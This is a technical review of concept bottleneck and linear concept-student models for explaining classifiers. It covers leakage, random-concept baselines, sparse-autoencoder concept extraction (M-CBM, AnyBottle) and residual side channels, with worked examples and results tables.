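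They also explain why far fewer random concepts than activations can be enough. Activations are usually correlated, so they fill only part of the available space. Suppose a layer has three activations, but the third is always the sum of the other two, so every image gives (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂). Take two arbitrary directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). The scores are

c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = −z₁

so z₁ = −c₂ and z₂ = c₁ + 2c₂. Two meaningless scores recover all three activations, and a student can use them to compute any linear probe.

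The general proof has three assumptions:

- The activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions.
- The original network's classifier is linear from this layer on.
- There are at least m random directions, and any function applied to the scores afterwards is invertible.

The student can then reproduce the network's output exactly. If the function applied to the scores is curved, such as tanh, the final layer would have to undo it first, which a linear student can't do. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of random directions needed to roughly preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the layer's width. Recovering the prediction from those scores may then take a non-linear classifier.

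### How a named concept goes wrong

Random directions are an extreme case, but even a direction carefully trained on striped things can fail to detect stripes. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a set of concept directions faithful if it has the lowest possible error against the true concepts on the images the student will be used on. They identify two reasons why directions are not faithful.

A shift in the data can make concepts less accurate. Concept directions often come from a separate collection of images, where "striped" may look different. To measure the shift, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two collections apart from their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1.8 when it is wrong 5% of the time. Half the divergence is one term in an upper bound on the concepts' error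 on the new images. Calculating the divergence requires no concept labels for those images. Its correlation with the actual change in error was above 0.9 on synthetic images and above 0.85 on birds.

The other is systematic error in labels made by a machine. Instead of using a separate collection, many methods ask CLIP or an object detector which concepts each training image contains. Let c̃ be the machine's label for a concept, c\* the true one and f_j any activation. Directions trained on the machine's labels are also best for the true labels if

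E[(c̃ − c\*) f_j] = 0

for every concept and activation. Perfect labels satisfy this, and so do wrong labels whose errors are unrelated to the activations. A model that reports a boat whenever it sees water does not. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure both the average size of the errors and their correlation with the activations.

They tested both problems on drawings of a single object with a known shape, colour and texture. They then compared a trained final layer with a fixed one that applied the correct rule for turning concepts into the 36 classes.

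| Training images and labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, trained final layer | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of image, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of image, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Same kind of image, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Same kind of image, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
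| Same kind of image, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures are visible when the final layer is trained. In the last row, the model is perfectly accurate with a trained layer but barely better than guessing with the correct rule. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rarely recognised the concepts in these drawings. Its concept accuracy is still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from most drawings, so "absent" is usually the right answer.

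The measures also have limits. The average correlation between errors and activations was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues call Grounding DINO the preferred labeller by this criterion, yet its concepts were by far the worst under the correct rule. The cosine similarity between learned and true directions is unreliable too. It was only 0.02 for the model trained with random noise, even though that model identified 98% of the concepts correctly.

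### Leakage

A concept score can also be right about its concept and still carry information beyond it. Scores of 0.83 and 0.91 for "striped" both mean that stripes are present, but the difference between them may help to tell a tiger from a zebra. This is called leakage, and researchers described it well before the recent work on random concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that concept scores in bottleneck models encoded more than the concepts. They blamed joint training, in which the scores are also trained to help predict the label, and suggested training the concept encoder without the label. Later that year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this doesn't solve the problem. They trained an encoder to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to tell odd from even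 using only those scores. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were useless and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image looks like a 4, which gives information about which other digit it is.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the label depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive. A classifier given the signs of only two numbers cannot exceed 75% accuracy, because the third number decides the label in half of the cases. A model trained jointly with only those two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the missing number.

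Mahinpei and colleagues also tried random concepts, each indicating which side of a random boundary an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, yes-or-no values | Accuracy, real-valued scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all the pixels reached 99%. The networks that predicted the label in these experiments had hidden layers, so a linear student might have extracted less information about the label.

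### Measuring leakage

By 2025, researchers were measuring leakage in units of information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the true concepts and ĉ the scores. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. If that is 1 bit, and also knowing the scores reduces it to 0.4 bits, the leakage is 0.6 bits. To estimate it, one trains a classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compares their average log losses. On synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally moved in the right direction. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable classifiers, though some estimates came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

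*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) splits leakage into two kinds. Concepts-task leakage occurs when a concept's score is more informative about the label than the concept's true value is, and interconcept leakage occurs when the score is more informative about other concepts. The paper lists four main causes: too few annotated concepts, too little weight on predicting them correctly, concept representations that can hold too much information, and a final layer of the wrong form. The last could affect linear students in particular. If a label depends on an exclusive-or of two concepts, a linear layer can't compute it from their true values, but a jointly trained encoder can compensate by putting the exclusive-or into one of the scores.

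A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both of Parisini and colleagues' measures to four kinds of concept model. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for one called ECBM. ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't have to carry extra information about the label.

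These measures also can't detect a meaningless concept. If a concept is "falls to the left of random boundary 17" and a yes-or-no score for it is always correct, the score contains exactly as much information as the concept, so leakage is zero. A leakage score can also be high when the concepts are error-free, as it was for one model in Schmalwasser and colleagues' drawings experiment. Its trained final layer scored 0.56 on a leakage measure called NICC, higher than the models with worse concepts. Makonnen and colleagues' measure was close to zero for all the models, as it should be, because shape, colour and texture determine the class and leave no uncertainty for leakage to reduce. Tests for leakage and tests of whether concepts are faithful therefore can't replace each other.

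### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be benign. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the concepts has to be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the score that represents the concept. With 22 bird concepts, a model built to avoid leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 extra unnamed inputs, trained to predict well when given the true concepts, was 73.3% accurate.

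The two models' final layers were also similar. For a typical class, they shared 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the non-leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why only one of them should count as interpretable. One reason is that the comparison leaves out hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed inputs, which could together outweigh the top five. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that these smaller weights contribute a lot to the predictions.

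The argument is more convincing for someone who wants an accurate classifier with a partial explanation than for someone who wants to know which concepts matter. It also depends on keeping the leaked information separate, whereas an ordinary linear student mixes it into the single number for each concept.

### What escapes the objection

Using few concepts helps, because a small set of directions can't reproduce an arbitrary probe. How small the set must be depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy, not on the width of the layer. The simplest check is to compare the named concepts with the same number of random directions. If the named concepts do much better, their directions contribute something, although that could still be label information rather than the meaning of their names.

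Turning scores into yes-or-no values removes the small differences that leakage depends on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad-hoc way to restrict information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with uninformative concepts was highly accurate with real-valued scores, and its accuracy fell to about 50% with binary ones, as it should have. However, a model using Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 random yes-or-no concepts still reached 78.3% accuracy, so binary scores reduce leakage but don't eliminate it when there are many concepts.

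Parisini and colleagues go further and hold that a binary model can't leak at all if its final layer learned from the true concept values rather than predicted ones. Such a layer can't learn to use errors or hidden patterns in the scores. Training the layer this way is also similar to the correct-rule test that exposed the bad concepts in the drawings, so it is a useful check even for a student that will use real-valued scores.

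Comparing the scores with human labels is the most direct test of whether a concept means what its name suggests, but it can miss a concept that is right for the wrong reason. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a model that correctly detects a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, although the evidence for them peaks on the lamp's stem and the background. Their model, EA-CBM, learns from outlines of the relevant regions. Training rewards the model when disturbing the region that shows a concept lowers its score more than disturbing other regions of the same image. Across six datasets, its evidence fell in the right region 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points more often than the best earlier model's. Its final layer is an ordinary weighted sum, so region checks are compatible with a linear student.

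### What this means for InFiConD

InFiConD's students use 584 real-valued scores, which leaves a lot of room for leakage. But the scores aren't a linear map of activations, because InFiConD takes each concept's maximum over segments and clips negative values at zero. The highest score for "dog" may come from one segment and the highest for "grass" from another, so no single matrix V turns a photograph's activations into its scores. Clipping also can't be inverted, so the reconstruction proof doesn't apply.

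Neither step rules out the problem, however. On photographs where each word has the same winning segment and no score is clipped, the student is exactly a linear probe on the vectors of those segments. Clipping also loses nothing if another concept points in exactly the opposite direction, because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Few words have exact opposites in CLIP-S4's space, but there are 584 words, so the other scores may retain much of the information that clipping removes from one. If the students are in effect linear probes, they are probes of CLIP-S4 rather than of the teacher, Q2L.

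In addition to a control with random words, one could threshold the scores to see how much the students depend on small differences between them. Pascal Context's pixel labels also make it easy to compare the scores with human judgement. For a concept such as "grass", one could check whether the score is high when a photograph contains grass and whether the winning segment is the grass.

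## Which concepts does the student need, and how many?

A linear student that is allowed hundreds of concepts can be nearly as accurate with random concepts as with sensible ones. The choice of concepts matters more when the student has only a few, and a short list is also easier to read.

### Experts, language models and autoencoders

The 112 bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' model came from people. The concepts on such a list have clear meanings, and anyone can check the scores against annotated photographs. But people can list only the concepts they already have, and a network may have learned others. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which researchers extracted such unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

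A language model can list concepts in minutes from the class names alone, but it hasn't seen the images, so some of its concepts are impossible to see. Srivastava and colleagues give "loud music" as an example in *VLG-CBM*, and De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" in a list meant for photographs of skin lesions. According to *Concepts from Representations*, even visible concepts may not capture how the images in a particular dataset differ, or the encoder may be unable to tell them apart.

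A sparse autoencoder gets its concepts from a network's activations instead. It computes features h from the activations a, then rebuilds the activations from them:

h = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)

â = W_D h + b_D

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j h_j, so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately using little total feature activity. Each feature's column in W_D is its concept direction. The features have no names at first. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on CLIP's activations, then named each feature with the word whose CLIP vector was closest to its direction.

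These features reflect what the network represents, but their names are guesses, and they can be incomplete in ways that are easy to overlook. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two such problems. In splitting, one concept is spread over several features. In absorption, a broad feature stays inactive on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature activates instead. If there is also a "poodle" feature, a "dog" feature might be zero on a photograph of a poodle, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

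Filtering the features can create another gap. *Concepts from Representations* uses a language model to score the named features and discard those that look like shortcuts, such as concepts describing the background. This makes sense for building a reliable classifier, but a student used to find out whether its teacher relies on backgrounds needs those concepts.

### Taking concepts from the target model

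De Santis and colleagues' method, M-CBM, extracts concepts from the network it is meant to explain. It has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, with at most four features per activation, and remove features that rarely respond.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 names the feature, without using class names.
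3. Have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not.
4. Train a new layer to predict these labels from the network's activations, then a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concepts.

M-CBM includes the third step because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature detects. Training a new concept layer on labels for "yellow legs" should make the score match that name more closely, but it may also move the score away from the feature the network actually had. The network supplies the concepts, but the final layer learns from the true labels instead of the network's outputs, so M-CBM is not strictly distillation either.

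Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts extracted from an ImageNet classifier. The bird classifier had 278 concepts and the skin-lesion classifier had 73.

The extracted concepts also seem easier to learn. For birds, M-CBM's concept layer scored an image with the concept above one without it 90% of the time, against 62% for a version of VLG-CBM with concepts from a language model. For skin lesions, the figures were 81% and 73%. However, each model was tested on its own concepts and machine-made labels. In M-CBM's labelled images, the original feature was also either strongly active or inactive, which probably made the test easier.

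### Accuracy with five concepts

Comparing concept sets fairly requires a limit on how many concepts a model can use. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. They recommended comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily inspect five concepts. The table gives accuracy at that level, with the same CLIP encoder for every model.

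| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| LM4CV | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| LF-CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

LaBo did far better on CIFAR-100 in tests without such a limit, which suggests that it needs many concepts, although the encoders also differed. LM4CV does worse than random concepts because every class uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts in total, even for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

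When a model uses many concepts, a list of the top five explains a prediction only if the others barely affect it. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on birds by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. Predictions changed on 49% of images for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, but on 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained at an NEC of 5.

Even a low limit doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean anything. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP with a ResNet-18 on the bird dataset, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy, well above LF-CBM's 53.5% and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.8%. The ResNet-18's activations presumably separate the species so well that a few random combinations of them are enough to classify most birds.

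VLG-CBM's own figures are also inflated, because it labels a concept only on images of the classes to which the language model assigned it. If "red crown" can be marked only on images of one species, learning to detect "red crown" is almost the same as learning to detect the species. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, and VLG-CBM still came close to the original network's accuracy on birds with one or two concepts per prediction. When they labelled every concept on all the images, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts.

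De Santis and colleagues also replaced NEC with another measure, because an NEC of 5 with three classes allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, and a varied class may need many concepts across its images even if it needs only a few for each one. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts that account for 95% of a class's score, averaged over images and classes. Each concept's share is the absolute value of its score times its weight.

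For the photograph with the wheel and handlebar in the first worked example, the contributions to "bicycle" were 1.8, −0.1 and 2.1, and their absolute values add up to 4.0. The two largest add up to 3.9, which is over 95% of that total, so the count is 2. The count is also 2 for "car" and is 3 for "aeroplane", so the average, the NCC for this photograph, is 2.3. The NEC is 3 because every class has three non-zero weights.

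At an NCC of 5, the results were as follows.

| Model | Source of concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | The network itself | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, all images labelled | Language model | 69.1% | 64.6% | not run |
| LF-CBM | Language model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| *Discover-then-Name* (better of two encoders) | Autoencoder on CLIP | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

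M-CBM loses 3 to 7 points compared with the original network, much less than the alternatives. The last row suggests that an autoencoder alone isn't enough. General features from CLIP did badly on birds and skin lesions, while features from a network trained for the task did well. Both the encoders and the concepts differ, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Meaningful concepts lose their advantage as the NCC limit rises. On birds, M-CBM was clearly better with its real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly from about 10 upwards.

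### How AnyBottle chooses concepts

M-CBM's ImageNet model uses only about five concepts at a time, but its vocabulary still contains 2,648. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues try to shrink the vocabulary by using a teacher to decide which concepts to keep.

A frozen encoder turns each image into a list of vectors, one per patch. The teacher is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on the encoder's overall vector for the image. The candidate concepts are the 8,192 features of a sparse autoencoder, which runs on every patch. A concept's score for an image is its highest value on any patch. Before selecting concepts, Stammer and colleagues fine-tune the autoencoder so that the teacher gives nearly the same outputs on reconstructed vectors as on the originals.

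Selection then proceeds in rounds. Let Y hold the teacher's outputs, with one row per image, and let C hold the scores of the concepts chosen so far, plus a column of ones. The first step is a least-squares fit:

Ŵ = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀY

R = Y − CŴ

R is the residual, the part of the teacher's output that no weighted sum of the chosen concepts can reproduce. The column of ones accounts for the teacher's average output, so adding a concept that responds equally to every image leaves R unchanged.

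To narrow down the candidates, the next step takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and compares the patches that influence the teacher's output with those that influence the student's. Gradients for the correct class identify the teacher's patches. The student's are easier to find, because each concept's contribution comes from the patch where the concept is strongest. A patch that influences the teacher but not the student is a blind spot. The candidates are features active in the blind spots of at least three images, and the 30 strongest and most widespread form a shortlist.

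Each concept on the shortlist gets the score

s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists the concept's values on all the images. The concept with the highest score joins the student. Suppose there are four images and one class, with residuals of 2, −1, −2 and 1. Concept A has values 1, 0, 0 and 1, and concept B has 4, 4, 1 and 1. Both give a product of 3 with the residual, but A's length is 1.41 and B's is 5.83, so A scores 2.12 and B only 0.51. A responds just where the student's output is too low, whereas B is also strong on the second image, where the output is already too high.

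The square of the score is how much the concept would reduce the squared error if the other weights stayed fixed. In the example, A would remove 4.5 of the total squared error of 10, and B would remove 0.26. The next round refits all the weights, which can only reduce the error further.

After each addition, the student trains again on the larger set. Selection stops when any of these conditions holds:

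- No candidate is left, or all the scores are tiny.
- The student's accuracy on validation images is within a set tolerance of the teacher's, usually 0.1 points.
- Neither validation accuracy nor the share of the teacher's output explained has improved for a set number of rounds.
- The limit of 300 or 500 rounds is reached.

The method then returns the set with the best validation accuracy. On Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains that helped the student recognise chainsaws.

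The last stage trains a linear layer that works with any prefix of the list, meaning the first concept, the first two, and so on. At each training step, the method picks a prefix length at random and sets all later concepts to zero, a technique called nested dropout. At inference, the model can add concepts in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence for a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

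The teacher is used to select the concepts, but this last stage sets their final weights using the true labels instead of the teacher's outputs. AnyBottle can therefore end up more accurate than its teacher.

### How many concepts were enough?

Stammer and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets. They also ran a version that added concepts at random from the same pool. The gaps in the table are differences in accuracy relative to the teacher, in percentage points. Accuracy is averaged over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

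| Dataset | Classes | AnyBottle: concepts | AnyBottle: gap | Random: concepts | Random: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |
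| Average | | 145 | −0.4 | 231 | −2.1 |

On five of the six datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe trained on the whole dictionary, counting only features that were active on the test images. A few dozen concepts can evidently replace thousands of features. InFiConD's 584 concepts for 20 classes look excessive by comparison, though its students had to handle photographs of several objects.

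Careful selection usually mattered less for accuracy than the averages suggest. Without the skin lesions, the average gap is 0.08 points for AnyBottle and 0.14 for random selection. Selection did shorten the list on those five datasets, to an average of 85 concepts instead of 192. The scoring rule without the search for blind spots gave 191 concepts and a gap of 1.3 points over all six datasets, so both parts of the method helped.

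Skin lesions were much harder. AnyBottle needed 447 concepts for seven classes, about half of the dictionary's active features, and was still less accurate than a teacher that was itself weak. It reached 90% of its own final accuracy with 135 concepts, compared with 27 or fewer on Imagenette, the dog breeds, and the mixed animals and machines. The original autoencoder was trained on everyday captioned images, and without fine-tuning, AnyBottle trailed the teacher by 12.4 points. Fine-tuning mattered about as much as selection, which suggests that the original dictionary lacked some concepts the task needed.

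M-CBM had only 73 concepts for the same kind of skin-lesion images. Using about five per prediction, it was 5.2 points less accurate than its original network on the same class-averaged measure. One likely reason it needed so few concepts is that its network had been trained on skin lesions, while AnyBottle used a general encoder.

Stammer and colleagues also tried yes-or-no concepts, which leave less room for leakage. On average, this version used 200 concepts and had a gap of 0.9 points. Most of AnyBottle's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on small differences between scores.

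A short list of concepts can be named more carefully than a long one. AnyBottle uses an automated agent that generates and edits images to test what activates each concept, which would be impractical for 8,192 features. The names can still be wrong. The agent called one Imagenette concept a "gas-station fuel nozzle", but several of the images that activated it seem to show a chainsaw handle.

### Text and the weak teacher

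AnyBottle works on text with a different encoder and autoencoder. With a trained teacher on top of the language model Gemma-2-2B, a student using about 94 concepts classified AG News articles into four topics with 90.4% accuracy. A linear probe with 31,477 active features had the same accuracy. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify the role of a sentence in a medical abstract, a student using 100 concepts reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for a probe with 25,893 features.

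The results were much worse with a weak teacher. Stammer and colleagues prompted a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, to name the class in one word, without training it for the task.

| Dataset | Teacher | AnyBottle | Concepts | Probe on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 69.7% | 70.5% | 30 | 88.3% |
| PubMed-20k | 27.9% | 43.8% | 23 | 70.9% |

(The teacher's accuracy is calculated from AnyBottle's accuracy and the reported gap.) The probe shows that the dictionary contained enough information for a much better classifier. AnyBottle didn't find one, partly because its residual measures what the teacher's output contains rather than what the task requires. The stopping rule probably made this worse, since selection ends once the student matches its teacher's accuracy, which happens early with a poor teacher. Training on the true labels improved the final weights but couldn't restore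 concepts that selection had left out.

The concepts were also hard to describe. A language model wrote a description of each concept and then used it to predict how strongly the concept would respond to new documents. For AG News, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.47 with the trained teacher but only 0.09 with the prompted one. The two set-ups used different language models and dictionaries, so the teacher may not be the only cause of the difference.

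### Do autoencoder features make better inputs?

AnyBottle's match with its trained teachers fits broader tests on language models, in which autoencoder features rarely beat raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks on text. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

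The feature-based classifiers won on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels, where a few meaningful inputs should be most useful. Using each feature's highest value over the whole text, instead of its value on the last token, raised the win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation baseline could also use the whole text.

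The choice of baseline may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a study more favourable to feature classifiers compared them with baselines that saw only the last fragment. They add that they cannot draw a firm conclusion because the studies also differ in models, data and feature selection.

A linear student needs to be readable and about as accurate as a raw probe, not more accurate. Results on images look promising. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), most probes on autoencoder features from three image encoders were more than 85% accurate on a 100-class task. The more serious problem in Kantamneni and colleagues' results is that some features didn't mean what they seemed to mean. One feature detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly but didn't respond to the French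 translation. Another identified places in Italy with near-perfect accuracy, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a student using it would be accurate but give a wrong explanation.

Which features an autoencoder finds may also depend on chance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the same activations several times, each from a different random starting point. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the language model's predictions had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The cause was a single direction that contained nearly all the variation in the activations, which each run rebuilt from a different set of features. After Delisle and Tan handled that direction separately, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred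 in the affected models. Gemma-2-2B, the model behind AnyBottle's better text results, had much less of this problem to begin with.

AnyBottle's repeated runs don't test for this kind of instability, because Stammer and colleagues ran selection three times per dataset but fine-tuned only one autoencoder for each dataset. A newly trained dictionary might produce a different list of concepts with similar accuracy. Rocchi and colleagues suggest using human-labelled concepts as a partial check. If adding together a few autoencoder features recovers the direction for "striped" found from labelled examples, the dictionary has captured at least one concept that people recognise. The dictionary can still contain other concepts that nobody thought to label.

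## What recovers the lost accuracy, and what does it cost in transparency?

Better concepts can recover some of the accuracy that a linear student loses. If the concept set is fixed, the other options are to add an uninterpreted path around the concepts, give weights to combinations of concepts, or train several students and use each one for different inputs.

In the earlier worked example, the teacher's logit was 4AB + D, where A and B are concepts and D is a factor missing from the concept set. The best weighted sum of the concepts had a squared error of 2. Half of that came from the missing factor, and half came from the interaction between A and B, which a weighted sum can't represent.

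| Student | Score for the class | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum | −1 + 2A + 2B | 2 |
| With a residual path | −1 + 2A + 2B + r(a) | 0 |
| With an interaction | 4AB | 1 |
| Two linear students | 4B if A is present, otherwise 0 | 1 |

The residual r(a) is a weighted sum of the teacher's activations. If those activations come from the teacher's last hidden layer, the teacher's logit is also a weighted sum of them, so the residual can supply everything the concepts miss. The other two students have no access to D, so they can remove only half of the error.

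### A path around the concepts

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a hybrid version of their post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Alongside the usual linear layer on the concept scores, the hybrid has a second one that uses the activations directly:

score of class j = b_j + Σ_k w_jk c_k + r_j · a

Here r_j is a list of weights, one per activation. The residual also has its own bias, which is left out here. Training first fits the concept weights as if there were no residual and freezes them. It then fits the residual so that the total score predicts the true labels as well as possible. Fitting both parts together would make the division between them arbitrary. The concept scores are themselves weighted sums of the activations, so part of the prediction could move from the concepts to the residual without changing the output.

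| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| COCO-Stuff (20 objects) | Mean AP | 77.0% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Birds | Accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

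AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The residual closed 76% to 94% of each gap.

The hybrid's recovered accuracy isn't evidence that the concepts are good. The concept scores are weighted sums of the activations, so the hybrid's total score is too, which makes the hybrid a linear probe. For the two CIFAR datasets, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original network" in the table is also a linear probe on the same activations, so the hybrid could match it with any concepts, including random ones. The small gaps that remain must come from the training, for example from the penalty on the residual's weights.

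A residual can also change the prediction that the concepts alone would give. The table below uses the photograph from the first example, with invented residual values.

| Class | Score from concepts | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2.8 | −1.5 | 1.3 |
| Car | 1.2 | +0.9 | 2.1 |
| Aeroplane | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The model now predicts "car", although the weights on "wheel" and "handlebar" are unchanged and still favour "bicycle". The residual can even cancel a single concept. Suppose a concept's score is (2a₁ + a₂)/5 and its weight is 3, so it contributes 1.2a₁ + 0.6a₂. A residual with weights of −1.2 on a₁ and −0.6 on a₂ cancels this on every image, and a reader would see a weight of 3 on a concept that has no effect. Two-stage training makes exact cancellation unlikely, because training chose the concept's weight to reduce the error. Partial cancellation is still possible,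 and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ from its weight.

On the two CIFAR datasets, the residual rarely changed predictions when the concept part was confident, and they report that its changes only fixed mistakes. But adding the residual raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 52% to 68%, so the concepts alone would have given the wrong answer for nearly a quarter of the images that the hybrid got right. With 527 concepts from CLIP instead of the original 170, the concept part reached 60.0% and the hybrid 69.1%, which lowers that share to about 13%. With a larger concept set, the hybrid relies less on the residual, but the concept part becomes more like an ordinary linear probe.

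*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in text. Its model splits the activations just before the output into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The developers kept the residual. Without it, the model scored about 0.31 instead of 0.36 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues. Random guessing scores 0.25, so removing the residual lost almost half of the model's advantage over chance.

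### Measuring and limiting the side channel

Yuksekgonul and colleagues left explicitly limiting the residual to future work. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a way to measure how much a model relies on a sidechannel and a penalty to reduce that reliance. They use "sidechannel" for any uninterpreted information that reaches the prediction alongside the concepts, including the hybrid's residual.

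The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model's predicted class stays the same when the side channel has one fixed value for every input, such as its average over the training data. If fixing the side channel changes the prediction on 30 out of 100 photographs, the score is 70%. Dropping the residual from the CIFAR-100 hybrid lowers accuracy by 16 points, so the score would be at most 84%.

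Debot and Marra also give a formula for how far the score on a test set may be from the true score. They calculate that a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%. The score counts only changes in the predicted class, so a side channel that raises the probability of "malignant" from 51% to 99% would not affect it.

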